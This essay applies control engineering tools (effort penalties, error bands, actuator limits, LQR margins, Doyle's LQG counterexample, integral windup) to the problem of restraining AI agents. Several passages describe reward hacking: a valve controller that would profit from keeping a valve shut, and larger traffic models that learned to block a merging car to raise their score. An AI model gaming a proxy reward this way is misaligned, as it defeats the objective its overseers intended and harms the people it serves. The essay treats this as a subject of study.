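# Control effort penalties, error bands and actuator limits as models for restraining AI agents

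## What it means for a controller or an AI agent to push too hard

Control engineering deals with keeping a physical quantity, such as the speed of a car or the temperature of a room, close to a chosen value. A controller that responds too strongly can make that quantity swing back and forth instead of settling, and engineers have three standard tools relevant to this problem. An effort penalty is a term in the formula the controller minimises that grows with the size of its commands. An error band is a range of outcomes treated as equally good, so that small errors prompt no correction. An actuator limit is a ceiling on what the hardware can deliver, whatever the command. Engineers design around the limits they cannot remove and sometimes add lower ones on purpose.

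Developers of AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves, use methods similar to those of control engineers. They penalise a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, give it goals that it can finish, and penalise it for each action, each call to an outside tool or each token (a word or piece of a word). *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Whether control methods suit AI agents depends on what goes wrong when a system pushes too hard, and two quite different things can go wrong.

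### Too much gain

A thermostat set to 20 °C controls a heat pump that can both heat and cool a room. The room is the plant, the system under control. The heat pump is the actuator, the part that carries out commands. The thermostat is the controller. It measures the temperature, subtracts it from 20 to get the error, and sends the heat pump a command that depends on the error. The command changes the temperature, which changes the next command. Engineers call this loop feedback.

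The simplest thermostats switch the heating fully on or fully off. Åström and Murray (2008) explain in *Feedback Systems* that such a controller always applies the maximum correction, so a tiny change in the error can move the actuator from one end of its range to the other. The temperature then tends to oscillate around the setting, which is often good enough in a house. A gentler design makes the command proportional to the error. The multiplier, k, is called the gain, and it determines how strongly the controller responds to a given error.

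Suppose the thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes, and one unit of command shifts the room by 1 °C before the next reading. (Ignore the heat that leaks through the walls.) Each new error is then the old error minus k times the old error, or (1 − k) times the old error. A room that starts 4 °C too cold behaves like this, with minus signs for a room that is too hot:

| Gain k | Error at start | After 10 min | After 20 min | After 30 min |
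|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −6 | 9 | −13.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, the room warms steadily, and with 1.5 it overshoots but still settles. With any gain above 2, such as 2.5, the loop is unstable because each overshoot is larger than the error before it. A real heat pump would soon saturate, meaning that it reaches its maximum output and larger commands have no further effect. The room would then swing between too hot and too cold by a roughly constant amount.

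In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat could make a house's temperature oscillate violently. He compared the motion to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings back and forth past an offered cigarette. He also calculated how much feedback various plants can tolerate. Some can tolerate any amount, but a plant that only passes on its input after a fixed delay can tolerate a gain of up to 1. The safe limit on gain therefore depends on the plant, particularly on how late the effects of a command arrive.

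Designers have good reasons to turn the gain up, although instability is the chief risk of doing so. A low-gain controller is slow, and strong feedback makes the result depend less on the details of the plant. In an example from Åström and Murray, a cruise control takes a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds whether the car weighs 1,000 kg or 3,000 kg, with no adjustment for the mass. Low gain also leaves a larger steady error. A purely proportional thermostat supplies no heat at zero error, so a room that leaks heat settles somewhat below its 20 °C target, and the lower the gain, the colder the room. Engineers usually correct this by adding integral action, a term that accumulates the error over time.

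The unstable thermostat's fault lies entirely in the strength and timing of its response. Its goal is right, since the occupants want 20 °C and would be pleased with zero error.

### The wrong reward

A program that learns by reinforcement learning could control the same room without anyone setting a gain. The program, or agent, tries commands and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the (possibly random) rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, treats reinforcement learning as optimal control of a plant whose behaviour nobody knows in advance.

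A designer still has to write the reward. The true objective is to give the occupants comfort at a bill they can afford. No sensor measures that directly, so the designer has to use a proxy reward, a score computed from things that sensors do measure, such as temperature and electricity use.

A small change to a reward can turn a sensible proxy into a perverse one. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotels. Its reward subtracts points for discomfort, for energy use above a target, for moving the valve and for holding it open. An obvious addition would be a bonus for using less energy than the target. The designers set that bonus to zero, because with it a closed valve would earn reward while comfort collapsed. With their weights for air-handling units, the discomfort penalty cannot exceed 0.4 points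 per five-minute step, however hot the room gets, so a bonus of more than 0.4 would reward the agent for keeping the valve shut. The designers predicted this failure rather than observing it, since the agent has so far run only in shadow mode, logging advice that nobody carries out. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) describes a milder case in a simulated building, in which more discomfort seemed to be "ultimately profitable for the agent".

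Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. A stricter definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes from Laidlaw and colleagues, needs a reference policy, which here could be the old thermostat. Suppose the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together while the old thermostat is running, so the proxy looks trustworthy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the old thermostat did.

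The damage from pushing a proxy reward too hard often appears late in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy score usually goes with real quality early on, until the agent reaches unfamiliar kinds of output where it no longer does. Overoptimization is training past the point at which more proxy reward means less of the true objective. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a recent instance, in which the proxy rises while a separate measure steadily worsens. More capable agents may reach this point sooner. In a simulated highway task from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), both the proxy and the true reward seemed to favour fast-flowing traffic, but while smaller models let a waiting car merge, larger ones learned to stop it because that improved their score.

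Wiener (1960) also described this failure in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is what they want, rather than a "colorful imitation" of it.

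### Why the difference matters for the tools

The unstable thermostat and the closed valve both look like cases of a machine pushing too hard, but they differ in whether the controller's own measurements reveal the problem. In the unstable room, the error that the controller is supposed to reduce grows instead. In the hotel with the closed valve, the score is excellent, and the problem is discovered only when a guest gets too hot. Turning down the gain completely fixes the unstable room. Weaker optimisation can keep an agent from closing the valve for a while, as the smaller traffic models kept the merging lane open, but closing the valve would still earn more reward.

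Engineers built the classical tools for the wrong gain. They did not build them for the wrong objective.

Control engineers also get their objectives wrong all the time. Recht points out that the cost function, the formula a controller minimises, is entirely up to the engineer, who keeps refining it until the controller meets its specifications. The linear-quadratic regulator, for example, minimises squared error plus weighted squared effort, but few people care about squared error for its own sake. An engineer uses the formula to get an aircraft that flies well, and changes it if the aircraft flies badly. This works because the range of possible surprises is small. For a known linear plant and a long time horizon, the optimal regulator is a fixed linear response to the plant's state, and an engineer can examine what it does. A large neural network that writes text or operates a computer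 has vastly more ways to earn a score, and nobody can check them all beforehand.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) places both AI and control theory within what Russell calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell argues that this model becomes untenable in the real world because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. Perrier is more hopeful, and lists badly specified rewards among the problems that control theory's rigour could help with. Rigour would surely help in describing the plant, but it seems less promising for the objective, because a precisely stated objective can still be wrong. For example, by Ali and colleagues' own reasoning, a closed valve would have earned their energy bonus even if they had specified its size more precisely.

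The classical tools may still help when the objective is wrong, since a penalty or a ceiling may limit how far an agent exploits a bad reward, although neither corrects the reward. Experiments would have to show how much they help, and for a language model those experiments first require a way to measure effort.

### Measuring departure: KL divergence

A valve has a position and a motor has a voltage, and an engineer can square either one to get a measure of effort. A sentence has no comparable size. Developers of language models measure something else, namely how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of a reference policy, which is often the same model before reinforcement learning. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy P and a reference policy Q, it is

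KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every possible action x. In words: for each action, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, counting each action as often as the new policy chooses it. The unit is the nat.

Two outcomes are enough to see how it works. Say the old thermostat turns the heating on at half of its readings, and the trained agent turns it on at nine readings in ten. Then

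KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the policies, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping the same two policies gives 0.511 nats. The divergence is large when the agent often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If an agent always turns the heating on, and the old thermostat did so once in a hundred readings, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the old thermostat never did so, the divergence is infinite.

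A KL penalty subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a penalty weight β (beta), from the agent's reward. With β at 2, moving from five readings in ten to nine in ten incurs a penalty of 0.74 points, so the agent must gain more than that in proxy reward for the move to increase its total reward. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the change is good, so it is the same whether the extra heating warms cold tenants or overheats a room with a faulty thermometer.

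### Three grades of parallel

The hotel controller of Ali and colleagues contains all three classical tools, so it is a convenient case for asking how useful the parallel between control and AI is. Its reward penalizes opening and moving the valve, but does not penalize discomfort within a band of half a degree. A limiter outside the part that learns lets the valve command change by at most ten percentage points per five-minute cycle.

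The parallel between controllers and AI agents is strongest when the same equation describes both. For example, the limiter applies the same clipping formula to a command from a neural network as to one from an ordinary thermostat, so in both cases the valve command is guaranteed never to jump by more than ten points. When the equations match, a theorem from control engineering also applies to AI, provided its assumptions still hold.

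A weaker kind is a shared mechanism, where the mathematics differs but the cause and effect are the same. In a thermostat, an error band is usually a dead zone, a rule that does nothing while the error is small. The band in the hotel reward instead removes the reward for correcting small errors, so the penalty for moving the valve gives the agent a reason to leave it still. Small errors stop driving the actuator in both cases, but the learning agent is also penalized for holding the valve open. This gives it a reason, which a dead zone alone would not, to let the room drift to the warm edge of the band. A shared mechanism therefore provides a good guess about what an AI system will do, but someone still has to test it.

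The weakest kind is a resemblance in wording only. A large reward and a high gain both sound like pushing harder, but increasing them has different effects. In the heat-pump room, multiplying the gain by ten, from 0.5 to 5, makes the loop unstable. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, because the ranking of policies stays the same. The size of the reward does matter once there is a KL penalty with a fixed weight, because multiplying the reward by ten then has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty weight by ten.

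## Charging for effort: the linear-quadratic regulator and its margins, 1960 to 1978

An engineer who sets a gain by hand, as in the heat-pump room, has to guess how strongly the controller can respond before the loop starts to oscillate. With the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the engineer instead chooses a penalty for error and a penalty for effort, and calculates the gain from them.

The mathematician Rudolf Kalman published the theory in 1960, the same year as his method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements, now called the Kalman filter. Economists mainly remember the filter, as Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) point out in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, although his work on control also influenced their field. An LQR that measures the system's full state tolerates large errors in its model of the system, but one that relies on a Kalman filter to estimate the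 state may tolerate almost none.

### From two penalties to a gain

The simplest plant has one number for its state, the error x, which changes according to

dx/dt = ax + bu.

Here u is the controller's command, b (taken as positive) is the actuator's strength, and a describes how the error changes when nobody intervenes. The error dies away if a is negative, as when a warm room cools to the outdoor temperature, and grows if a is positive, as when a broom balanced on a fingertip starts to fall.

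The controller has to minimise the total cost

∫ (q x² + r u²) dt,

from now until the indefinite future, where q is the weight on squared error and r is the penalty weight on squared effort. Call the lowest achievable cost V(x), since it depends only on the current error. Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and command, which makes the cost four times as large, so V(x) must have the form Px² for some number P.

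The next step is to find P. Over a short time dt, the controller incurs a cost of (qx² + ru²)dt, while the remaining cost Px² changes by 2Px(ax + bu)dt. With the best command the two cancel exactly, because whatever the controller pays now it no longer has to pay later. With any other command their sum is positive. So

0 = min over u of [ qx² + ru² + 2Px(ax + bu) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(bP/r)x. The best controller is therefore purely proportional, with gain K = bP/r. Putting this command back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves

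q + 2aP − b²P²/r = 0,

which is the one-state version of the Riccati equation. Its positive root gives the gain:

K = (a + √(a² + b²q/r)) / b.

Only the ratio of q to r matters. With this gain in place, the error obeys dx/dt = −√(a² + b²q/r) x, so it always decays. Here are the results for b = q = 1:

| Penalty weight r | Gain K, unstable plant (a = 1) | Gain K, stable plant (a = −1) | Decay rate of the error, both plants |
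|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.05 | 9.05 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 1.005 |

As the effort penalty r grows, the gain on the stable plant falls towards zero, because the error will disappear without control and waiting minimises the total penalty. On the unstable plant the gain never falls below 2, however large r becomes.

Any gain above 1 would stop the error from growing, but a controller with a very heavy effort penalty uses a gain of 2 because the penalty applies to effort summed over time. Starting from an error of 1, a controller with gain K uses a total squared effort of K²/(2(K − 1)), which is 2.25 for a gain of 1.5, 2 for a gain of 2, and 2.25 again for a gain of 3. With a gain of 1.5, the controller sends smaller commands at first than with a gain of 2, but the error lasts longer and it has to keep sending them. An effort penalty therefore doesn't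 necessarily make the response weak, since keeping total effort low on an unstable plant requires a fairly firm response.

### How the shape of the penalty changes behaviour

Designers square the effort largely because this gives easy equations. A one-step problem is enough to compare squaring with the alternatives. A controller has a target distance d and chooses a move u to minimize (d − u)², the square of the distance left over, plus some penalty for moving.

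With a squared penalty, ru², the best move is d/(1 + r), so every move shrinks by the same proportion. With an absolute-value penalty, r|u|, the best move is zero when d is smaller than r/2 (a dead zone) and d − r/2 otherwise. With a hard limit, the controller moves the full distance if it can and otherwise stops at the limit (saturation). The table also includes a fourth-power penalty, ru⁴, and sets r and the hard limit to 1.

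| Distance d | Squared | Absolute value | Fourth power | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 1.61 | 1 |

The first two columns differ because of how each penalty treats the first bit of movement. Under a squared penalty, that first bit adds almost no penalty, so some correction is always worthwhile, even for a tiny error. Under an absolute-value penalty, it adds as much as any other bit, so a small error is not worth correcting. A squared penalty therefore won't keep a valve still when the error is small, no matter how large the weight. But an absolute-value penalty does little to restrain large moves. It takes half a unit off a move of 10, while the squared penalty takes off 5.

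The fourth-power penalty comes close to a hard limit because it barely affects small moves and becomes very steep beyond 1. Higher powers come even closer, which matters for safety as well as behaviour.

### The margins that came with the squared penalty

Every design relies on a model of the plant, and the model is always somewhat wrong. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes American military specifications for flight controls, which demand stability margins to cover errors in the data, changes in the environment, wear, and mistakes in maintenance. Engineers express these as a gain margin and a phase margin. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's real strength can differ from its assumed strength before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how far the timing of a wave travelling round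 the loop can shift, in degrees of the wave's own cycle, before the loop becomes unstable.

The LQR has good gain and phase margins, even though its formula includes no penalty on fragility. If the actuator on the one-state plant delivers m times the assumed effect, the error obeys dx/dt = (a − mbK)x, which is stable as long as mbK exceeds a. The formula for K makes bK at least 2a on an unstable plant. The gain margin therefore allows the actuator to lose up to half its assumed strength or exceed it by any amount.

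For plants with more states the argument is geometric. Cut the loop open, send in a steady wave of frequency ω, and compare it with the wave that comes back. A complex number L(ω) records the comparison, with its length giving the amplification and its angle giving the shift. Because feedback subtracts, a wave that comes back with L = −1 keeps itself going for ever, and the loop is on the edge of instability. In 1964 Kalman proved that an LQR with one actuator satisfies

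|1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

So L stays outside the disc of radius 1 centered on −1, which covers the real line from −2 to 0. If the actuator's strength changes by a factor m, instability begins only when mL = −1, or L = −1/m. For every m above one half, that point lies inside the disc, so L cannot reach it. A shift in timing can cause instability only for a wave that comes back at its original size, and every such wave outside the disc is at least 60 degrees away from −1.

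The linear-quadratic regulator's guaranteed margins are a gain anywhere from one half to infinity and 60 degrees of phase. According to the history in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), P. K. Wong's 1975 MIT master's thesis extended the gain result to plants with several actuators whose strengths all change at once. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) then covered a wide class of other changes in the plant, including shifts in timing.

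The guarantee has conditions, and several of them are easy to overlook:

- The controller must measure the full state of the plant. An estimate is not enough.
- The weights must be positive, and the cost must not contain terms that multiply error by effort, as MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, a set of lecture notes, spells out.
- With several actuators, each must have its own separate effort penalty. Lehtomaki and colleagues constructed an LQR whose penalty mixed two actuators together, and an arbitrarily small error could destabilise it.
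- The controller must act continuously. Postlethwaite (2000), answering an engineer's question about LQR robustness, noted that a controller working from periodic samples only approaches these margins as the sampling rate rises.

The heat-pump room illustrates the last condition because its sampled loop becomes unstable at any total gain above 2. With equal weights on squared error and squared effort, the best gain is 0.62. The margin is therefore comfortable but finite, and the loop becomes unstable if the heat pump is more than about 3.2 times as strong as the design assumed.

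The delay that a 60-degree phase margin allows depends on the speed of the loop. On the unstable plant in the first table, the loop stays stable with a delay of up to 0.60 time units when r is 100, but only 0.13 when r is 0.01. A smaller penalty on effort makes the loop faster, and 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, takes less time in a faster loop.

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, found that the guarantee can extend to a nonlinear plant, as long as the command enters linearly, the penalty grows as the square of effort, and the controller still has access to the full state. They also considered steeper penalties. If the penalty grows as the 2n-th power of effort, the guarantee covers a fall in the actuator's strength to 1 − 1/(2n) of its assumed value. That is one half for a squared penalty, three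 quarters for a fourth power and nine tenths for a tenth power. Penalizing large commands more severely thus leaves less room for a weak actuator, because a controller designed to avoid large commands will not send one when a failing actuator requires it.

### What the weights mean

Engineers revise the weights until the controller behaves acceptably, as Recht noted. They lower r if an aircraft responds sluggishly and raise it if the aircraft wears out its motors.

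Kalman's inequality gives a mathematical reason not to read too much into the final weights. A stable controller that responds linearly to the full state satisfies the inequality if and only if it is optimal for some quadratic cost. Suppose someone tunes the unstable one-state plant by trial and error and settles on a gain of 3. That gain is exactly optimal for q = 1 and r = 1/3. These weights reproduce a controller that worked, but the engineer never judged that effort matters a third as much as error.

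The weights are better understood as tuning knobs. Recht (2026) argues in *At least it's an ethos?* that somebody adjusting several linked control loops would probably prefer one set of error weights and one set of effort weights to a few dozen gains with no clear relation between them. Changing one weight moves all the gains together in a sensible direction.

Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) were early critics of quadratic optimal control. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, they argued that using it to keep an industrial plant near a steady state was usually not feasible and could have serious defects where it was. Safonov and Fan credit them with seeing that the theory had left out an essential requirement, that a system should remain safely stable when the gains of its loops change in any combination. The proof of the multi-actuator margins several years later addressed part of their criticism.

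The criticism also held up on actuator failure. The guarantee covers an actuator working at half strength but not one that stops working, even if the plant would be stable without control. Lehtomaki and colleagues conceded this and gave an example from a study of the Trident submarine's automatic depth controller. When one of its two actuators reached its limit, the whole loop became unstable.

### Doyle's counterexample

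The first condition was the more damaging problem, because real plants rarely have a sensor for every part of their state. An aircraft may measure its pitch rate but not the exact airflow over its wings, so the controller has to work with an estimate.

The standard solution, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, joins the LQR to a Kalman filter. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real plant and feeds it the same commands. Whenever the real measurement differs from the model's prediction, the filter corrects the model's state by a fixed multiple of the difference. The controller then applies the LQR gains to the model's state as if it were the plant's true state. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian (following the bell curve), no other controller has a lower expected cost.

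By 1975, LQG had produced disappointing results on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan recount that in one classified study, an LQG controller for the Trident made the simulated submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader, a jet fighter, concluded that engineers needed common-sense techniques to modify designs based on pure theory. It was still possible that these designs were poor and that LQG itself guaranteed some margin, perhaps smaller than the LQR's.

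The full abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." In less than two pages, John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, showed that these regulators have no guaranteed margins.

His plant has two states and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The command u acts on x₂, which drives x₁. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise v of intensity 1. A random disturbance w, of intensity σ, enters both states equally. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so the effort weight is 1.

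For this plant, the optimal gains are f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the controller and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter. The controller sends u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates, and the filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of both estimates.

Now let the actuator deliver m times each command, while the filter goes on assuming that m is 1. The stability of the combined system, with its two true states and two estimated ones, depends on a polynomial of the fourth degree. All its coefficients must be positive. Doyle showed that only the last two depend on m, and they are

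d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

The second of these becomes negative as soon as m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). Since f grows with q and d grows with σ, raising either q or σ can make df arbitrarily large and so bring the limit on m arbitrarily close to 1. The next table gives the full range of stable values of m, with q and σ set equal. The last column is for a controller that measures both states, with the same plant and cost.

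| q and σ | Stable range of m with the filter | Stable range of m with both states measured |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.924 to 1.0625 | 0.5 to infinity |
| 1 | 0.921 to 1.056 | 0.47 to infinity |
| 100 | 0.938 to 1.007 | 0.16 to infinity |
| 10,000 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | 0.02 to infinity |

In the bottom row, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.02% stronger than expected. The controller in that row is still optimal in the sense that no other controller has a lower expected cost if the model is perfect.

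Adjusting the weights does not solve the problem. An engineer with a fragile design might raise q, so that the controller responds more firmly, or assume a larger disturbance σ, so that the filter relies more on the sensor and less on the model. Doyle observed that many engineers thought both changes made a design less sensitive. Here both make it more sensitive, because both increase df. A heavier effort penalty has the same effect as lowering q. It helps slightly, but f can't fall below 4, for much the same reason that the gain of the unstable one-state plant couldn't fall below 2. Since d can't fall below 4 either, the upper margin never exceeds one part in sixteen, or about 6%, which is far too small for most real hardware.

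When m reaches its upper limit, the plant has a pattern of motion that neither grows nor decays, and beyond the limit this pattern slowly grows. At the limit, x₁ and x₂ are equal and opposite. The error term penalises only their sum, so it is zero even when both states are far from where they should be, and only the effort term, which penalises the commands, still adds to the cost.

Doyle showed that no margin applies to all LQG controllers, though his abstract might suggest that all of them are fragile. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that some LQG designs have better margins than the corresponding design with full measurement. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a formula for how much model error a particular LQG design can tolerate. Doyle said engineers must test the margins of each design. His finding still changed how people saw the earlier guarantee.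 Recht calls the LQR's margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they vanish once the controller has to account for uncertain measurements.

### Recovering the margins

Doyle also suggested a remedy at the end of his paper, and he and Gunter Stein developed it over the next few years as loop transfer recovery. In this method, the engineer designs the filter for a fictitious disturbance.

The filter in the counterexample is designed for disturbances that hit x₁ and x₂ equally, so it corrects both estimates by the same amount. An actuator that is too strong causes an error that enters through x₂ alone. Loop transfer recovery adds fictitious noise there, where the command enters the plant. The filter then gives less weight to the predicted effect of the commands and more to the sensor measurements. As the fictitious noise grows, the loop's behaviour approaches that of the LQR with full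 measurement.

For Doyle's plant with q = 1, the calculation gives these ranges:

| Design | Stable range of m |
|---|---|
| Both states measured | 0.47 to infinity |
| Filter, disturbance on both states, intensity 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Filter, disturbance on both states, intensity 10¹² | 0.90 to 1.0000002 |
| Filter, disturbance at the actuator only, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| Filter, disturbance at the actuator only, intensity 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 |
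| Filter, disturbance at the actuator only, intensity 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 |

The upper margin depends much more on where noise is assumed to enter than on how much is assumed. Assuming a trillion units of noise spread over both states nearly eliminates the margin, while assuming the same amount at the actuator restores almost all of it.

This remedy makes the filter suboptimal for the disturbances that actually occur. In the last row of the table, one of the filter's two gains is about a million, so even slight sensor noise would make the estimates fluctuate widely. The method also requires a minimum-phase plant, roughly one that does not first move the wrong way when commanded. Some aircraft fail this condition because they briefly sink when the pilot pulls up. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the method secures the margins at either the plant's input or its output, but not necessarily at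 both.

A controller can keep Doyle's plant stable over a wide range of m without a second sensor. A PID controller, the most common type in industry, responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. With a standard tuning, a PID controller that measures only x₁ keeps this plant stable for any m from 0.33 to infinity, although it has no optimality proof and no explicit model of the disturbance. Partial measurement made the LQG controller's fragility possible, but the fragility came from optimising very precisely for one description of the plant and its noise.

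### Learning controllers on the same plant

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error and needs no explicit model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this avoids the problem, using a version of Doyle's plant sampled ten times per second. The agent's reward was the LQG cost with its sign reversed. They ran a simple search for good policies from 30,000 random starting points and computed each policy's reward exactly from the plant's equations, so noisy data did not affect the search.

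The best policy it found had a cost only 8.3% above the optimum. It was stable for actuator strengths between 0.963 and 1.011 times the assumed value, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for the optimal controller. The learned policy tolerated slightly more variation, apparently because it was not quite optimal. A policy trained this way in simulation might become unstable on a real robot whose motors were 2% stronger than assumed.

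Venkataraman and Seiler then looked for a remedy that needs no model. They increased the margins by multiplying the agent's commands in each training run by a random factor, up to 40% above or below 1. Wider variation gave larger margins but also a higher quadratic cost. Adding more random disturbance during training makes the optimal controller's margins smaller on this plant, as Doyle's formulas predict. As in loop transfer recovery, the uncertainty has to be added where the real error will occur. Venkataraman and Seiler also noted that lowering the effort penalty would degrade robustness further on this example, and that in more complex problems it can be hard to tell which change to the reward would help.

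Fragile plants also take more data to learn to control. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on the extra cost that comes from learning a controller from recorded data. Given enough data, the limit applies to any algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising linear controller. In an example modelled on Doyle's, they set the effort penalty and the sensor noise both equal to a number s and let s shrink. The sensitivity of the cost to errors in the learned model then grows as s to the power −3/2. When s is small, cutting it to a hundredth raises the minimum extra cost about a thousandfold. Because that minimum is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the learner needs about a thousand times as much data to bring it back down. So a low effort penalty combined with a very good sensor requires an extremely accurate model.

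### From estimated states to estimated objectives

These results apply mathematically to an agent that controls a partly observed linear plant. Venkataraman and Seiler's agent faced the same equations as Doyle's controller and ended up with the same weakness. All of these designs included the squared effort penalty, but it protected the loop only when the controller had access to the true state.

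This might extend, by analogy, to agents whose objective is itself an estimate. The reward for a language model often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. That prediction stands in for the true objective much as x̂ stands in for x. If the analogy holds, an effort penalty that would be strong enough with the true reward might be far too weak with the estimated one. The same might apply to KL divergence from a reference policy, which replaces squared effort as the penalty in such training.

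This is only an analogy. In Doyle's plant the cost function is known and correct, only the state is uncertain, and the failure is an instability. An agent with a faulty reward can fail without becoming unstable, as with the closed hotel valve. Nothing in language model training corresponds exactly to the actuator factor m, so there is no margin to calculate, and there is no known equivalent of the disc that L cannot enter.

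The LQR's margins were an unintended by-product of the squared penalty, and they depended on a condition that early users could easily take for granted. By analogy, a penalty that appears to keep an AI agent safe in experiments with an accurate reward needs a separate test with the imperfect reward the agent will have in deployment.

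## Actuator limits: windup, lost stability and accidents, from 1959

An LQR's command grows in proportion to the error, so a large enough error always produces a command that the hardware cannot carry out. A heavier effort penalty usually makes this rarer, but only a hard limit rules out large commands altogether, and every actuator has one. Often the limit only slows the response, but it can also destabilise a loop that had worked well until then, as it did in the Trident submarine's depth controller.

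### Limits on size and limits on speed

An actuator can saturate in magnitude or in rate. Magnitude saturation limits the size of the output, and engineers write it as sat(u), the command u cut off at −U and U. Rate saturation limits how fast the output can change. For example, a valve may be able to reach any position in its range, but it needs time to get there.

A magnitude limit weakens the response without delaying it. If the controller commands 4 and the actuator delivers 1, the plant reacts as if the gain had dropped to a quarter. A rate limit also makes the response late. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the tail surfaces of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. Suppose the command to such a surface swings smoothly from side to side, once per second. After the first few swings,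 the surface moves like this:

| Commanded swing | Actual swing | Lag behind the command |
|---|---|---|
| ±4° | ±4° | none |
| ±10° | ±6.5° | 0.14 s |
| ±13° | ±6.5° | 0.17 s |
| ±20° | ±6.5° | 0.20 s |

A lag of 0.17 seconds is a sixth of a cycle here, or 60 degrees, which equals the full phase margin that the LQR guarantees. So a loop can be comfortably stable for small commands and unstable for large ones. A pilot can easily make this worse, because it is tempting to push the stick further when the aircraft responds late, and a larger command lengthens the delay.

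### Integral windup

Magnitude limits cause a different problem for controllers with integral action, because the accumulated error can keep growing after the actuator reaches its limit.

Integral windup occurs when a controller keeps accumulating error after its actuator has reached its limit. For example, in a controller with an integral gain of 1 and no proportional term, the command equals the accumulated error. If the actuator limit is 1 and the error is +1 for 10 seconds, the actuator saturates after one second, but the accumulated error keeps rising to 10. When the plant then overshoots and the error becomes −1, the accumulated error falls by 1 per second. The actuator therefore pushes at full strength in the wrong direction for 9 more seconds, and the push takes another second to fall to zero and reverse.

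The most common remedies are called anti-windup. One of them, back-calculation, feeds the undelivered part of the command back into the integrator:

dI/dt = e + (sat(u) − u)/T.

Here I is the accumulated error, e is the current error, u is the command and T is a time constant that the designer chooses. Below the limit, sat(u) equals u and the extra term vanishes. Above the limit, the extra term is negative and holds the accumulated error down. With a constant error of 1, the accumulated error can rise no higher than 1 + T, where the extra term cancels the error exactly. In the same example:

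| Anti-windup | Accumulated error after 10 s | Extra time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 s |
| T = 10 s | 6.9 | 4.7 s |
| T = 1 s | 2.0 | 0.69 s |
| T = 0.1 s | 1.1 | 0.07 s |

Even with a very small T, the command takes a second to fall from 1 to 0. This is normal for integral action with this gain, and anti-windup schemes are not meant to change it.

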